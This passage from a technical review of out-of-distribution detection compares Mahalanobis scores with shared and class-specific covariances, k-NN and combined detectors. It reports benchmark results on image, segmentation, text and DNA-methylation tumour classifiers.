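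Mahalanobis scores were rarely in the top groups on these datasets. Normalising the features improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG networks and in 61% on transformers, but the normalised score seldom reached a top group. The plain score reached some top groups for far data when the VGG networks had trained with the option to abstain. Projecting the VGG features onto their main directions improved the plain score in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not enough to reach a top group.

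The results were different on ImageNet, where the researchers tested 47 pretrained networks on eight OOD datasets with 21 scores. The normalised Mahalanobis score was best in 34% of the 376 combinations of network and dataset, more often than any other score, while the plain Mahalanobis score was best in 6%. The normalised score was the best single choice for the ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT-B/16 networks, but not for the 16 ResNet-50s. With classifiers built on DINOv2 features, it was also in the top group on far data for three of the four training sets.

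The study explains part of this variation through neural collapse, the contraction of each class around its mean. The researchers compared the difference in eight measures of collapse with the difference in detector rankings for every pair of networks. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the architecture and training method. They then trained a model on the VGG networks to recommend a shortlist of detectors from the collapse measures alone.

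On ResNet-18 networks, the best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best overall than any single fixed choice did. On ImageNet, a random shortlist of the same size (about eight detectors) did almost as well as the recommended one, with an average shortfall of 1.25 against 1.05. Measuring collapse therefore helps to choose a detector mainly within closely related convolutional networks.

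Every Mahalanobis score in the study uses a shared covariance, so its rankings cannot show whether class-specific covariances would have done better. Class-specific covariances would have been hard to use in the ImageNet tests, because the researchers fitted the scores to 100 training images per class. That is too few to make each class's covariance invertible when the network has 768 or 2,048 features.

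### Detection without a Gaussian

If the best covariance changes from case to case, one response is to fit no Gaussian at all. In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detection, which stores the feature vectors of the training images, usually scaled to unit length. For a new input it computes the Euclidean distance to each of them and takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest,

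$$r_k(z)=\|\hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\| .$$

The detector flags the input if $r_k$ is large. The method needs no labels and makes no assumption about the shape of a class, so it can follow curved or divided clusters. In $d$ dimensions, the density near $z$ is roughly proportional to $k/(N r_k^{\,d})$, so ranking inputs by $r_k$ is equivalent to ranking them by estimated density. The objections to density as a measure of familiarity therefore also apply to this method.

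k-NN detection avoids estimating a covariance, but it still has to decide how much each direction counts. Euclidean distance gives all directions equal weight, so it does not magnify the low-variance directions that exposed house numbers in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. This may be why it trailed the normalised Mahalanobis distance in the 44-network benchmark. The method also depends on how common each class is. With $k=50$, a class with 20 training images can't supply its own 50th neighbour, so all its members tend to look unfamiliar.

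Memory and computation grow with the size of the training set. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 768 features, the stored vectors take about 3.9 gigabytes, and an exact search needs about 980 million multiplications per image. That is more than full class-specific covariances require and about 700 times as many as a shared covariance requires. Keeping only a sample of the training images, or searching approximately, reduces these requirements.

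Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine k-NN detection with a Gaussian that uses different features. They record the largest and smallest value entering each activation layer of the network, which gives only two numbers per layer. After a transformation that makes these numbers more symmetric, they fit one label-free Gaussian to them and add 1 to every variance. The final score is

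$$-\sqrt{n}\,\log r_k(z)+\log p(v),$$

where $v$ contains the extreme values, $p$ is the Gaussian density and $n$ is the number of features. High scores mean familiar inputs. A true density estimate would multiply $\log r_k$ by roughly $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so the formula gives the neighbours much less weight than a product of the two densities would. The extreme values also restore some information about magnitude that scaling the vectors to unit length removes.

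The values are average AUROCs, measured with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The ImageNet rows use an older grouping that counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD.

| Training data | OOD data | Gaussian on extreme values | k-NN | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
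| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

The combination beat k-NN in five of the six rows, usually by less than two points. The CIFAR-100 averages combine very different results on individual datasets. The Gaussian detected house numbers with an AUROC of 98.8%, compared with 84.2% for k-NN, but it reached only 60.4% on handwritten digits and 68.0% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding it to k-NN therefore raised AUROC by 13.5 points on house numbers and lowered it by 4.6 on digits, although both count as far OOD.

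Changing only the OOD dataset, with the same detector and network, changed AUROC by up to 38 points. No comparison of covariances on fixed features described so far shows a difference that large. COMBOOD's single Gaussian has no classes, so Rajasekaran and colleagues do not test whether classes should share a covariance.

### Segmentation, text and tumour diagnosis

Most of the evidence on shared and class-specific covariances comes from classifying photographs. Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, would suit class-specific covariances better, because each image supplies many feature vectors. (Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the gain in data is smaller than the number of pixels suggests.)

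In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) applied DDU to semantic segmentation and tested whether each class needs a separate Gaussian at every position in the image. They compared pairs of distant pixels and found that the mean features of one class at the two positions were much closer together than the means of different classes. They therefore fitted one mean and one covariance per class and used them at all positions, which saves a great deal of memory.

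On the Pascal VOC photographs, DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three networks. It also separated correct from incorrect pixels better than the ensemble at most thresholds. In one example, where the network mislabelled a large patch, the feature density was low across the whole patch, while the softmax entropy was high only along its edges. But the test images came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment tested the detection of errors on familiar images rather than OOD detection. It also included no shared covariance, so it does not show which covariance choice is better.

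For text, the features again made a large difference. In Ren and colleagues' tests on short user requests, fine-tuning the language model raised the AUROC of the plain shared-covariance distance by more than 22 points. Neither those tests nor the later few-shot work on requests included class-specific covariances.

Ziomek and colleagues tested changed conditions in text by training DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict scores from Amazon reviews and then applying it to reviews from other sites. TrustMix lowered the median loss from 1.54 to 1.40 on Google Play, from 1.57 to 1.35 on TripAdvisor and from 1.72 to 1.47 on Yelp. A combination of two standard uncertainty methods that don't use distances did almost as well, with 1.41, 1.40 and 1.47. Predicting a score is a regression task without classes, so this experiment can't compare shared and class-specific covariances.

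The medical example uses networks that identify tumours from DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that differ between tumour types. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained one network on sarcomas, which are tumours of bone and soft tissue, and another on brain tumours. They used each dataset as OOD data for the other network. A detector is useful here because an existing classifier gave a confidence above 0.9 to 14 of the 33 clinical samples the researchers collected of tumours from outside the training data.

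The paper's tables give these AUROC values:

| Detector | Sarcoma network | Brain-tumour network |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.0% | 84.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| Angle to one main direction per class | 97.6% | 95.7% |

(The Mahalanobis figures are uncertain. The paper's text gives 60.7% for the distance on the sarcoma network and attributes the 84.3% to the normalised version.)

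It is unclear from the method's description whether the classes share a covariance. The sarcoma network had 832 training samples in 65 classes, or about 13 per class, which is too few to give each class an invertible covariance over 500 features. By the formula for Gaussian features, even a shared covariance would inflate the distances of new samples almost threefold. For the brain-tumour network the factor would be only about 1.3, yet the unnormalised distance also performed worse than nearest neighbours there, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation. Alom and colleagues report no comparison of shared and class-specific covariances on the same features, so their results don't show which works better.

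The study also shows that kinds of shift can be hard to separate outside standard benchmarks. The sarcoma samples came from one type of measuring array and the brain tumours from another, so a detector could react to the equipment instead of the tumour. Six tumour types occur in both datasets, so the researchers could partly check for this. They set aside 98 samples of these types from the brain dataset and report that 72 samples of shared types received low OOD scores from the sarcoma network's angle-based detector. This suggests that the detector responded mainly to tumour type, but a Mahalanobis score with either covariance would need its own check.
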